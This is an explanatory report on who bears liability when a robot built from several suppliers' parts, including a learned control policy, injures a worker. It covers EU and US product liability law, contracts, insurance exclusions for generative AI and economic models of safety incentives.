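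A worker walks up to the robot at 1.6 m/s with a hand stretched out for an empty carton. The scanner reports the worker on time, and the brakes perform as their makers stated. With the new gripper, the box stops 53 cm from the worker's body and breaks the worker's wrist. With the old gripper, it would have stopped 95 cm away, out of the hand's reach.

### Software as a product in EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the old law still covers robots sold earlier. (The original text began a day later, but a correction changed the date, according to the law firm overview Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).)

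Under Article 10(1), the injured person has to prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them. The manufacturer can be liable without having been careless, so lawyers call this strict or no-fault liability. Article 7 defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider the product's foreseeable use, the effect of other products used with it, and any ability it has to keep learning after the sale. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration by people using machinery, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

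Article 4(1) of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. According to the recitals, this includes AI systems, whether they run on the device or in the cloud. A model vendor with no status under the Machinery Regulation therefore counts as a manufacturer if its policy injures someone. Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If an integrator builds a policy exempted this way into a robot for sale, the integrator is liable for any defects in it, and the policy's developers are not.

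Only people can claim, and Article 6 limits what they can claim for. The worker can recover medical costs, lost income and, where national law allows it, compensation for pain. The warehouse operator can't use the Directive to claim for crushed stock, because that is property used only for business.

### Whom the injured worker can claim from

| Party | Basis for a claim | Likely result in the gripper accident |
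|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Manufacturer of the robot, including the components it built in: Article 8(1)(a) | The main target, because it could foresee a gripper change and didn't guard against it |
| Arm, base and scanner makers | Makers of a defective component: Article 8(1)(b) | Probably not liable, because their parts did what the documents said |
| Model vendor | The same | Probably not liable, because the policy set neither the load nor the scanner distance |
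| Maker of the new gripper | Manufacturer of a product in its own right | Probably not liable, because the gripper works |
| Warehouse operator | Article 8(2), if its change was a substantial modification | Probably not a manufacturer, because a longer scanner setting would have dealt with the risk |

A defect in the robot as a whole is enough for the worker to bring a claim against the integrator, so the worker doesn't have to find out which component failed.

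The integrator has a possible defence under Article 11(1)(c), which frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The operator fitted the gripper later. The worker's best reply is that the robot was defective from the first day because it didn't check the gripper's weight. Industrial arms are made to take different grippers, so a court would probably find the change foreseeable. Under Article 13(1), the operator's mistake doesn't reduce what the integrator owes the worker.

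A component maker has an extra defence under Article 11(1)(f). It is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. If the integrator told the model vendor to train for full speed beside the shelf, and the robot is dangerous for that reason, the vendor can use this defence, but it has to prove what the integrator asked for. Its main evidence will be the interface agreement and the version records. A vendor that chose the speed itself can't use the defence.

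If more than one firm is liable, Article 12(1) lets the worker collect the full amount from any of them. Article 14 lets the firm that paid pursue the others under national law. Firms can divide the loss among themselves by contract, but Article 15 bars contracts that limit what the worker receives. If the model vendor is outside the EU, the worker can also claim against its importer or authorised representative.

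### Defects that arrive with an update

The defence that a defect arose after the sale is much weaker for software. Under Article 11(2), a manufacturer can't use it if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected digital service or a missing safety update, and that cause is within its control. Article 4(5) treats a manufacturer as having control if it consents to another firm's update or can supply updates itself.

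In the opening case, an integrator that had approved the new policy version would remain liable. If the vendor installed it without asking, the integrator could argue that the update was outside its control. That argument is weak if the integrator sold the robot and the policy as one package, because the recitals treat a third party's component as within the manufacturer's control when the manufacturer presents it as part of the product.

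Holding back a necessary update can also count against the integrator, for example if version 8 fixes a dangerous movement. But under Article 7(3), the release of a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

Article 17 generally ends the right to claim ten years after the product went on the market. For a robot sold in January 2027, that right ends in January 2037 unless somebody has substantially modified the robot, even if its policy is only a month old by then. The worker might argue that each version of the policy is a separate product with its own ten years, but the text leaves this unclear.

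### Evidence and presumptions

The firms hold most of the evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

Article 10 also lets the court presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them.

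| What the court can presume | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant doesn't disclose the evidence |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| A defect | The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use |
| Causation | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect |
| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely |

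The rule in the second row makes logging matter legally because, under the recitals, a product without legally required logging counts as breaking a safety rule. The rule in the last row was written with machine learning in mind. Under the recitals, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult.

The worker with the broken wrist may not need the last row of the table, because an expert can put the stopping times into the distance formula and show that the setting was 42 cm too short. The last row would matter more if the policy had swung the arm sideways for no visible reason and nobody could reproduce the movement. Even then, the worker would have to show that a defect was likely, for instance by pointing to earlier near misses of the same kind.

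Disclosure under Article 9 covers only the parties to the case. The worker who sues only the integrator can't use it to obtain the operator's maintenance records or the model vendor's training data, and the integrator can't use it to obtain the operator's record of the gripper change. Both would have to rely on national rules about evidence from third parties, which the Directive does not change.

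### How far the member states have got

Each country has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

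A directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties, so in a country that misses the deadline, the worker may have to rely on the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows.

The national laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that the proposals in Finland and Sweden use a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", and it isn't clear that the Directive permits this. Finland will also keep excluding the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, as Article 18 allows. That defence is most useful to makers of learned software, so the same robot may carry more legal risk in Finland than in Germany.

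### Defective design and missing warnings in the United States

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the *Restatement Third of Torts: Products Liability*, an American Law Institute summary that is not binding until a court adopts it. It covers manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. Liability is truly strict only for manufacturing defects, because a flawed unit is defective however careful its maker was. For a design defect, the claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk.

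For the example robot, the alternative would be a start-up check on the gripper's weight. Suppose the check costs $300 per robot. Suppose also that without it, a wrong gripper injures someone once in 5,000 robot-years, at an average loss of $600,000. Over ten years of service, the expected loss is

10 × (1/5,000) × $600,000 = $1,200

The check costs a quarter of what it saves, so leaving it out looks unreasonable. If it also stopped robots that were working properly, so often that each lost $2,000 of work, the integrator could defend leaving it out.

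The worker could also claim that the warning was inadequate. The handbook gave a 15 kg limit, but a court could ask whether it explained that exceeding the limit makes the scanner distance too short. Someone who reads "maximum load" may think it is about motor wear.

### The component-parts doctrine

Section 5 of the *Restatement* covers firms that supply only a part. The supplier is liable if the part is defective in itself and the defect causes the harm. If the part is sound, the supplier is liable only when

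1. it substantially took part in integrating the part into the design of the product,
2. the integration made the product defective, and
3. that defect caused the harm.

The rule exists because a scanner maker sells to thousands of customers, and making it review every customer's design would require it to be an expert in all their products.

A model vendor that sells the same weights to everyone is in a similar position, but one that fine-tunes the policy for a single integrator may not be. Under the official comment on section 5, a supplier can take a substantial part in integrating a component by designing it to perform specifically within the buyer's product. Building to the buyer's specifications, or giving technical advice, is not enough by itself.

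| What the model vendor does | Substantial part in the integration? |
|---|---|
| Sells standard weights, which the integrator adapts | No |
| Answers questions about camera positions and delay | Probably not |
| Runs a service on which the integrator fine-tunes the model with its own recordings | Probably not, unless the vendor's staff choose the data or settings |
| Fine-tunes the policy itself on recordings from the assembled robot | Arguable, and more likely if the vendor decides how the robot should move |
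| Also helps choose the gripper, cameras or speed, or tests the whole robot | Probably yes |

The fourth row is the hard case. On balance, a vendor that collects the recordings and judges when the result is good enough has taken part in the integration. The vendor could argue that it only built to order, but a specification for an ordinary part leaves the buyer to work out how the part fits the rest, while fine-tuning fits the policy to a particular arm, gripper and set of cameras. A policy can fail almost completely after a change to one of these, so it is difficult to say where making the part ends and integrating it begins.

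Even this vendor would probably not be liable for the gripper accident, because it fitted the policy to the old gripper and had no part in the combination that hurt the worker.

The doctrine can discourage firms from sharing information, because the vendor that knows least about the robot has the strongest defence. A vendor's lawyers may therefore advise it to stay away from the integrator's tests. The comment's protection for technical advice reduces this problem, since a vendor can report each version's reach and the positions of the training cameras without becoming a co-designer.

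### Dangers that come from somebody else's part

In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the Supreme Court of California considered whether a manufacturer is liable for parts that others add later. A sailor's family had sued the makers of valves and pumps on a warship, but the harmful asbestos came from replacement parts that other companies had made. The court held that a manufacturer isn't liable for harm caused by another firm's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use of the products.

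The US Supreme Court went further in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), a maritime law case. It held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires another part, it knows or should know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realize this. Three dissenting justices would have kept the duty with the maker of the dangerous part.

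The *DeVries* test fits a robot arm well because an arm requires a gripper. The arm maker's table of stopping times by load probably satisfies the duty to warn. A policy requires an arm, a gripper and cameras, and a buyer may not realize that a different gripper can make the robot drop boxes. A policy vendor that knew this from its own tests and didn't warn buyers would have a weak defense under *DeVries*. State courts aren't bound to apply the test outside maritime law, and a California court would start from *O'Neil*.

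### Whether US courts treat AI as a product

If a policy isn't a product, the worker can sue its vendor only for negligence and must prove the vendor was careless. The integrator's liability hardly changes, because a robot is a product regardless of the software it runs.

Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) reports that US courts had mostly held that software isn't a product, and calls a 2021 ruling in a Michigan robot case a possible outlier. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but only where they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the point. The case for treating a robot policy as a product is stronger than for a chatbot, because a robot policy outputs movements.

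US Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue the systems' developers under federal law.

### Holbrook v. Prodomax: one death and six defendants

The Michigan case shows how responsibility can narrow to one firm. Wanda Holbrook maintained robots at Ventra Ionia's car-parts factory. In July 2015, a robot entered the section where she was working and crushed her head. Her husband sued six companies in 2017, according to an opinion in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* from the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan. They included robot makers, Ventra's parent company Flex-N-Gate, and Prodomax, which had designed, built and installed the assembly line.

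Holbrook's employer, Ventra, was not among the defendants because workers' compensation is normally the only remedy against an employer. Ventra stopped paying that compensation in April 2016, claiming that she had acted outside the scope of her job, and later settled for $125,000.

The robot makers left the case first. According to Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019), one maker sent an engineer to the site, who found none of its robots near the accident. The court dismissed that maker before formal discovery, when the parties must hand over evidence.

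The claims against Flex-N-Gate took longer to resolve. In November 2020, the court kept the company in the case after evidence emerged that its own employees had helped test and reassemble the equipment. In September 2021, the court dismissed it on a technicality. The lawyers Alexander and Stegmaier explain that the claims concerned the programming of the line, which the court treated as part of a product. Under Michigan law, this ruled out the ordinary negligence claims, and both sides agreed that Flex-N-Gate was neither a manufacturer nor a seller. Treating software as a product therefore doesn't always help the injured person.

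Faegre Drinker reads the ruling as holding that software is a product. Alexander and Stegmaier read it more narrowly, and their reading seems better. The court said the programming didn't need to be a product by itself, because it was an essential component of the line. A model vendor that sells its policy separately can still argue that whether software alone is a product remains an open question.

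Prodomax, the remaining defendant, argued that misuse barred the claim because Holbrook had climbed over a safety wall without pressing the button that would have switched off the robots in that area. The judge disagreed. The wall was easy to climb when lowered, and Prodomax had foreseen the problem, since it had installed rising walls to make climbing harder. After the accident, a change to the program made all the robots power down when any door opened.

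An integrator that relies on a load limit in a handbook should expect the same reasoning. Law360's timeline of its case coverage, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, ends with the September 2021 ruling and lists no verdict or settlement.

### The suit against Tesla and FANUC

Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, alleges that he was helping a Tesla engineer take apart a FANUC robot in Fremont, California, in July 2023 when its arm struck him. Manufacturing Dive reports that he is suing both companies for $51 million and says his medical costs have reached about $1 million. Plant Services' *Tesla targeted by $51 million lawsuit* (2025) dates the complaint to 19 September 2025. The reports give only his allegations, which no court had tested at the time of publication.

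According to The Independent, Hinterdobler alleges that Tesla has refused to give him video of the incident, so one defendant may hold the best evidence. Manufacturing Dive describes him as a former Tesla employee. If he worked for Tesla at the time, Tesla would probably argue that workers' compensation is his only remedy against it. If that argument succeeded, FANUC would be left to face a dispute about a disassembly that Tesla organized.

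### Who pays first and who can recover

In both the US and Europe, workplace insurance pays first for the broken wrist, whoever is to blame. A US worker generally can't sue the employer as well. Many European countries have similar rules. In Germany, for example, an employer is liable to an injured worker only in narrow cases, mainly intentional harm.

The worker then claims the rest from the integrator, and the insurer usually wants to recover what it paid from the integrator too. Article 5(2) of the Directive allows insurers that take over the worker's rights to make such claims.

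Suppose an accident causes losses of 600,000 euros or dollars, and insurance covers 150,000. A court finds the warehouse operator 70% to blame and the integrator 30%. Some US states make each defendant liable for the whole loss, and others only for its own share, even when the employer is immune and its share goes unpaid.

| | EU, under the Directive | US state with liability for the whole loss | US state with liability for own share only |
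|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance pays the worker | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Integrator pays | 600,000 | 600,000 | 180,000 |
| Part of that which the insurer can claim | 150,000 | 150,000 | Up to 150,000 |
| Worker ends up with | 600,000 | 600,000 | As little as 180,000 |

In the first two columns, the integrator pays everything although the operator was mostly to blame. The integrator's chances of getting money back are poor. Article 14 covers recovery from other firms liable under the Directive, and the operator isn't one of them. National law may offer another route, but the operator's protection against suits as an employer can block it. Most US states also bar such a claim against an employer with workers' compensation cover, unless the employer agreed by contract to bear the loss.

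The result could change if the heavier gripper had needed a counterweight, because the operator would then probably have made a substantial modification. Under Article 8(2), the operator would count as the manufacturer of the modified robot. The worker's claim would then be against their own employer, and it isn't clear how this fits with national laws that protect employers. The integrator would try to show that the injury came only from the modification.

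The integrator is more likely to recover what it pays the worker if the model vendor's update caused the injury. It would pay the worker and then claim that the policy was defective. The vendor would reply that a longer reach is not a defect, and that the real problem was the robot's design, which did not limit where the arm could move. If the vendor had promised 14 days' notice of the update and gave none, the integrator would do better to sue for breach of the agreement.

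### Where proof fails

The worker needs evidence from several places, and the weakest point is often a record that nobody kept.

| Fact to prove | Who has the evidence | How proof can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The operator fitted a heavier gripper | Warehouse operator | The operator isn't a defendant, or put the old gripper back after the accident |
| The stopping distance was longer | Arm and base controllers | A later stop overwrote the log |
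| The integrator could foresee the change | Integrator's risk assessment | The assessment never mentions grippers |
| The policy didn't cause the movement | Model vendor's server | The vendor has deleted that version |

Leaving a hazard out of its risk assessment doesn't help the integrator much, because the test is what it could reasonably foresee. Losing track of which policy version was running is more serious for the firms than for the worker. Under the Directive, the worker can still win against the integrator by showing that the robot as a whole was defective, but the integrator can't prove its case against the vendor without knowing the version.

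In a US state where each defendant pays only its own share of the damages, the same missing evidence hurts the worker directly. The integrator can blame an absent vendor or an immune employer, and the worker does not collect any share shifted to either one.

### Whether learned systems leave a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), which gave the problem its name, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for some harms caused by machines that learn their behaviour. People are usually responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it, but the makers of a learning machine may be unable to do either. Having many suppliers seems to make this worse, since each firm controls only part of the robot.

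Strict liability is the standard answer to an integrator's argument that it couldn't have predicted what a policy would do, because a court can order the integrator to pay without finding it at fault. The Directive's recitals apply this to learning systems, so a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. California has removed a similar defence by statute. Since January 2026, a defendant there that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

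The reply works well for the broken wrist in Europe, where the worker recovers full compensation. It is weaker in the United States, where a design defect depends on whether a better design was reasonably available. If nobody knows how to make a policy that never drops a box, the claimant has to argue that the integrator should have kept people away from the load.

Even in Europe, strict liability covers only injuries caused by defects. Suppose the robot drops one box in a million, far fewer than human workers drop, and that box breaks a worker's foot. The worker would argue that nobody should have to expect a falling box, and the integrator would argue that no machine is perfect. Article 11(1)(e) also protects a manufacturer if the most advanced knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. A vendor might use this defence for a rare behaviour that no test had produced, although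 the integrator could answer that unpredictable behaviour from a learned policy is a well-known danger.

Lawmakers could close this remaining gap by making whoever operates a dangerous AI system liable for the injuries it causes even if the system had no defect, much as German law treats the keeper of a car. The European Parliament proposed this for high-risk AI in 2020. The Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, then withdrew it in 2025. Parliament is divided over whether to revive it, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

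Matthias's argument also concerns blame, which compensation doesn't settle. John Danaher (2016), in *Robots, law and the retribution gap*, points out that people want someone punished for a serious harm, and that a strictly liable company may not deserve punishment. For the example robot, the gap in blame is smaller than it first looks because, although the policy's movements may be unpredictable, people decided to leave out the weight check, to fit the gripper without asking, and to send an update without stating its reach.

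## Sharing the loss through contracts and insurance

Liability law determines who pays the injured worker. The firms are largely free to decide among themselves who ultimately bears the loss, and they usually do so in the supply contract, before any accident. Insurance moves part of the loss to a company that did not help build the robot.

### What the firms can settle among themselves

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another firm for a loss. The model vendor might indemnify the integrator against injuries that the policy causes, and the warehouse operator might indemnify it against losses from changes the operator makes without approval. In the gripper accident, the operator's indemnity could reimburse the integrator even where the operator's protection as an employer would otherwise block the claim. Firms can argue for years over whether the policy "caused" an injury, so a better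 trigger is a fact they can check in a log, such as the robot running a version the integrator hadn't approved.

A liability cap limits what one firm owes another, and software suppliers often set it at a year's fees. The integrator can negotiate exceptions, such as for updates the vendor installs without the integrator's consent, because the vendor can avoid that breach entirely.

A warranty is a promise that a statement is true, for instance that version 7 of a control policy never commands a reach beyond 0.9 m. If the statement is false, the integrator can claim against the vendor without proving that the policy was defective. The contract's liability cap usually applies to this claim too.

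The firms can also agree to share evidence with each other, which matters because court-ordered disclosure under the EU's Product Liability Directive covers only the parties to the case. The contract could require the vendor to keep every version for ten years, the usual limit on claims. With monthly updates, that is up to 120 versions per robot. Reed Smith notes that the limit is 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

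### What they can't settle

Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive prevents such contracts from limiting the worker's claim, so the model vendor cannot rely on its cap if the worker sues the vendor directly over a defective robot policy. The vendor would have to pay the whole award and then try to recover the amount above the cap from the integrator. A careful vendor therefore asks for an indemnity as well as a cap.

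Article 12(2) makes an allowance for small software makers. A manufacturer that has paid the victim loses its right of recourse, meaning its claim against the maker of the defective software, if two conditions hold:

- the software maker was a micro or small enterprise (fewer than 50 staff, and turnover or assets of no more than €10 million) when it placed the software on the market;
- the manufacturer agreed by contract to give up the right.

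*EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists this among the reform's protections for small producers. The protection is fairly weak, because the integrator has to agree to it and the worker can still sue the vendor. Its main value is probably the certainty that such a waiver is enforceable. A startup that belongs to a larger group may not qualify, since the size test counts linked companies. It also isn't clear whether a vendor that outgrows the limit loses the waiver for its next monthly version.

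### A 2 million euro award

Suppose a defective policy version leaves a worker permanently disabled, and a court orders the integrator to pay 2 million euros. The integrator has 1 million euros of insurance, and its contract caps the vendor's liability at 100,000 euros, a year's fees.

Suppose also that a test before release would have cut the chance of this accident by one percentage point. The last column shows what each party would save on average.

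| Party | Bears | Average saving from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | €100,000 | €1,000 |
| Integrator's insurer | €1,000,000 | €10,000 |
| Integrator | €900,000 | €9,000 |
| Total | €2,000,000 | €20,000 |

(If the insurance policy gives the insurer first claim on the vendor's 100,000 euros, the integrator bears a full million.)

If the test costs the vendor 3,000 euros to run and the integrator 12,000, neither will run it for its own benefit, although it is worth 20,000 to the group. The vendor would run it if the cap were above 300,000 euros. The integrator could instead buy the test from the vendor for a little over 3,000 euros, which would leave the integrator almost 6,000 better off. Buying the test may be easier to negotiate than a higher cap, but the integrator has to be able to check that the vendor did the work.

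The cap also protects the vendor only as far as the integrator can pay. If the integrator can raise only 500,000 of its 900,000 euros before it goes bankrupt, the worker can claim the missing 400,000 from the vendor, which then pays 500,000 in all. A vendor that relies on a cap should therefore ask how much insurance its customers carry.

### Placing the loss on the cheapest avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party will take only the precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent. The argument assumes the party knows the risk, can act on it and has enough money to pay for the harm.

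The cheapest avoider varies by accident. In the opening case it was the vendor, which could have prevented the accident with a message at almost no cost. In the gripper accident it was the integrator, which could have added a $300 weight check. For a worker crouching behind a pallet, it may be the operator, which can move the strap-cutting elsewhere. For dropped boxes, it is probably the vendor, because only the vendor can retrain the policy.

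A precaution also has to be dependable. An integrator that limits the arm's space doesn't need to rely on the vendor's message, so it is arguably the cheapest avoider in the opening case as well. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later proposed asking which party is best placed to compare the costs of accidents and precautions and act on the comparison. For most assembly hazards this is the integrator, which supports the Directive's choice of main target. For dropped boxes, an indemnity from the vendor would come closer to Calabresi's rule, but a cap of 100,000 euros removes most of its effect.

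### Why sharing one loss weakens effort

The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that members of a team who share one outcome put in too little effort. His model assumes that each member chooses its effort privately and that the others see only the joint result. Applied to the robot, let L be the expected accident loss, sᵢ the share that firm i bears and cᵢ the cost of its effort eᵢ. Each firm adds effort until

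−sᵢ · ∂L/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ)

The group would do best if each firm kept adding effort until −∂L/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ), which requires every firm's share of the loss to be 1. But the shares of a single loss add up to 1, so at least one firm does too little under any split. If the vendor agreed to bear all 2 million euros, it would test thoroughly, but the integrator would lose its financial reason to check the gripper.

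Holmström's solution is to let the payments add up to more than the loss. If an accident caused a loss of 2 million euros and the vendor, integrator and operator each paid that full amount, each would take full care, and the 4 million left over would go to an outsider. Suppliers are unlikely to sign such a contract, and it would give all three parties a strong reason to hide accidents.

The assumption that effort is private is only partly true here. The integrator can't see how carefully the vendor chose its training data, but it can see test records, version numbers and the date of a notice. Contracts can attach a fixed payment to each of these, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and use loss-sharing only for effort that nobody can observe.

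### When a weak rule on the integrator lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a general model maker and a specialist that adapts the model, much like the model vendor and the integrator. The vendor moves first and brings safety to a level β₀. The integrator then raises it to β₁. Revenue is r times the final safety level, and the vendor gets a share δ of it. Their profits are

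vendor: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

integrator: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

If either firm walks away, both earn nothing. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The table uses the paper's parameters (r = c₀ = c₁ = 1) with revenue split equally.

| Minimum safety level | Vendor's β₀ | Final β₁ | Vendor's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
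| 0.49 for the integrator only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the vendor, 1.00 for the integrator | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the second row, the vendor stops spending on safety because the integrator has to reach 0.49 anyway. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the integrator loses nearly all its profit. By the same formulas, a minimum just above 0.375 would cut safety by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form where the two firms share revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone backfires. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire.

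Both firms do better in the third row than with no rule. Without a rule, they could promise each other more effort, but the integrator moves last and would profit by doing less than it promised. Rules on both firms make the promises binding. A contract could do the same if each firm can check the other's tests.

EU machinery law resembles the second row in that the integrator has the duties and the vendor of a policy without a safety function has none. The effect seems unlikely for the stop function, because SIL 2 is probably well above what the firms would choose on their own. It is more plausible for dropped boxes, where no standard sets a rate. The model leaves out accidents and damages, so its firms invest in safety only because customers pay for it. It also lets the integrator make up any shortfall by spending more, but a real integrator often can't retrain the policy it bought.

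### Exclusions for generative AI

The 1 million euros of cover in the example may not exist. In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Two are for commercial general liability policies, the usual cover for injuries to outsiders. The third, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to product liability policies and removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Insurers have since gone from discussing AI exclusions to implementing them, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*.

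Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a broader, "absolute" exclusion from Berkley that covers any use, deployment or development of AI, which would include every learned component in the robot. The same article describes replacement cover from Testudo that pays for injuries but excludes firms that develop generative AI or customize foundation models. That leaves out the model vendor and any integrator that fine-tunes the robot's control policy.

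Other policies may still pay for some AI losses. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) gives the example of a logistics platform failure that disrupts a supply chain, which cyber or property policies might cover. Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury, so they would help more when a robot failure stops a warehouse than when it injures someone.

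### Whether a VLA counts as generative AI

The standard form defines generative AI as a machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". It lists text, images, audio, video and code as examples, but other outputs can count. Read literally, the definition covers a VLA, whose responses are movements. Many VLAs also refine random noise into their output, as image generators do.

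The integrator could answer that a motor command is unlike the items on the list, all of which a person reads, watches, hears or runs. If any output counted as a response, a network that only detects whether a person is in a picture would also be generative, and the word "generative" would add nothing. Independent Agent draws a similar line between regular AI, which processes data and makes decisions, and generative AI, which creates new content. US courts generally interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer.

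The literal reading is probably stronger for a VLA, particularly one that writes out a plan before it moves, but there is no settled case law. Many US courts read "arising out of" broadly, which increases the risk. In the gripper accident, the robot's control policy was not at fault, but it commanded the movement that broke the wrist, so an insurer could invoke the exclusion. In the 2 million euro example, the integrator would then bear 1.9 million. The integrator should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that robot control is covered.

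### Cover written for robots

Insurers in Asia have started selling the missing cover. An (2025, *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market*) reports that three large Chinese insurers have launched robot products since September 2025, and quotes a robot exporter whose foreign customers insist on insurance. In Japan, Tokio Marine & Nichido now covers companies that use autonomous robots (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans größter Versicherer für Versicherung für KI-gesteuerte Roboter ein*). Its premiums are about 20% higher than those for conventional industrial cover, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). A British policy for household humanoids followed in the autumn, and Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026) describes its terms.

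The Chinese policy wordings are the most useful for a robot with several suppliers, because they insure the makers. They include China Pacific Insurance's *人形机器人应用责任保险条款* (2026), for humanoid robots, and ZhongAn's *智能控制系统责任保险条款*, for intelligent control systems.

| Insurer | Who buys the cover | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Tokio Marine & Nichido | Company using the robot | Repairs, claims by third parties, and replacement workers or rented robots |
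| China Pacific | Maker of a humanoid or wheeled robot, or of its parts | Third-party claims over quality defects, and legal costs |
| ZhongAn | Supplier of an intelligent control system | Claims over design faults, software that doesn't match the hardware, lost network or power, and cyberattacks |
| Tokio Marine HCC | Household | Damage, theft, and claims if the robot injures someone |

ZhongAn's cover for mismatched software and hardware comes closest to covering the hazards of combining parts, and a model vendor might be able to buy it. China Pacific's policy requires a quality defect, so the insurer could contest a claim for an accident in which every part worked as documented. Both policies can cover accidents that happened before the policy began, back to an agreed date, but only if the claim is first made during the policy period. A maker that lets its cover lapse could therefore be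 uninsured against a claim made years later.

### What insurers ask to see

Insurers have little to base a price on. (Re)in Asia's *China moves to standardise clauses amid early-stage humanoid robot risks* (2026) lists scarce loss history, fast-changing technology and unclear fault as the difficulties. At the assumed rate of one injury per 5,000 robot-years, a thousand robots would produce one claim every five years, and the example policy would change 60 times in that period.

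Insurers therefore look at the robot itself. PICC told China Securities Journal (2026) that it starts from its records on industrial and service robots and adjusts for the humanoid's safety level, work setting and repair costs. It also visits laboratories and factories to examine the robot's "brain", "cerebellum" and "body" separately. Ping An's contracts let it adjust prices as loss data come in. Examining the parts separately could miss hazards that arise when they are combined, so the integrator should also offer its safety case and its tests of the whole robot.

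An insurer that understood those tests could restore some of the incentives that caps weaken. In the 2 million euro example, a test that would cost the integrator 12,000 euros saves the insurer 10,000 on average. If the insurer cut the premium by 5,000 euros for an integrator that ran the test, the integrator would gain 14,000 euros, more than the test costs, and so would run it. A flat surcharge would not give the integrator this reason to test.

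After an accident, insurers need to know the cause. In Hinton (2026), *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?*, Yoav Levy of the monitoring company Upstream explains that hacking, faulty software and misconfiguration can lead a robot to do the same damage, but each may point to a different party and a different policy. His company sells monitoring that would distinguish these causes, but his point is sound. If the example robot's records can't show which cause it was, a cyber insurer and a liability insurer can each refuse to pay and refer the integrator to the other.
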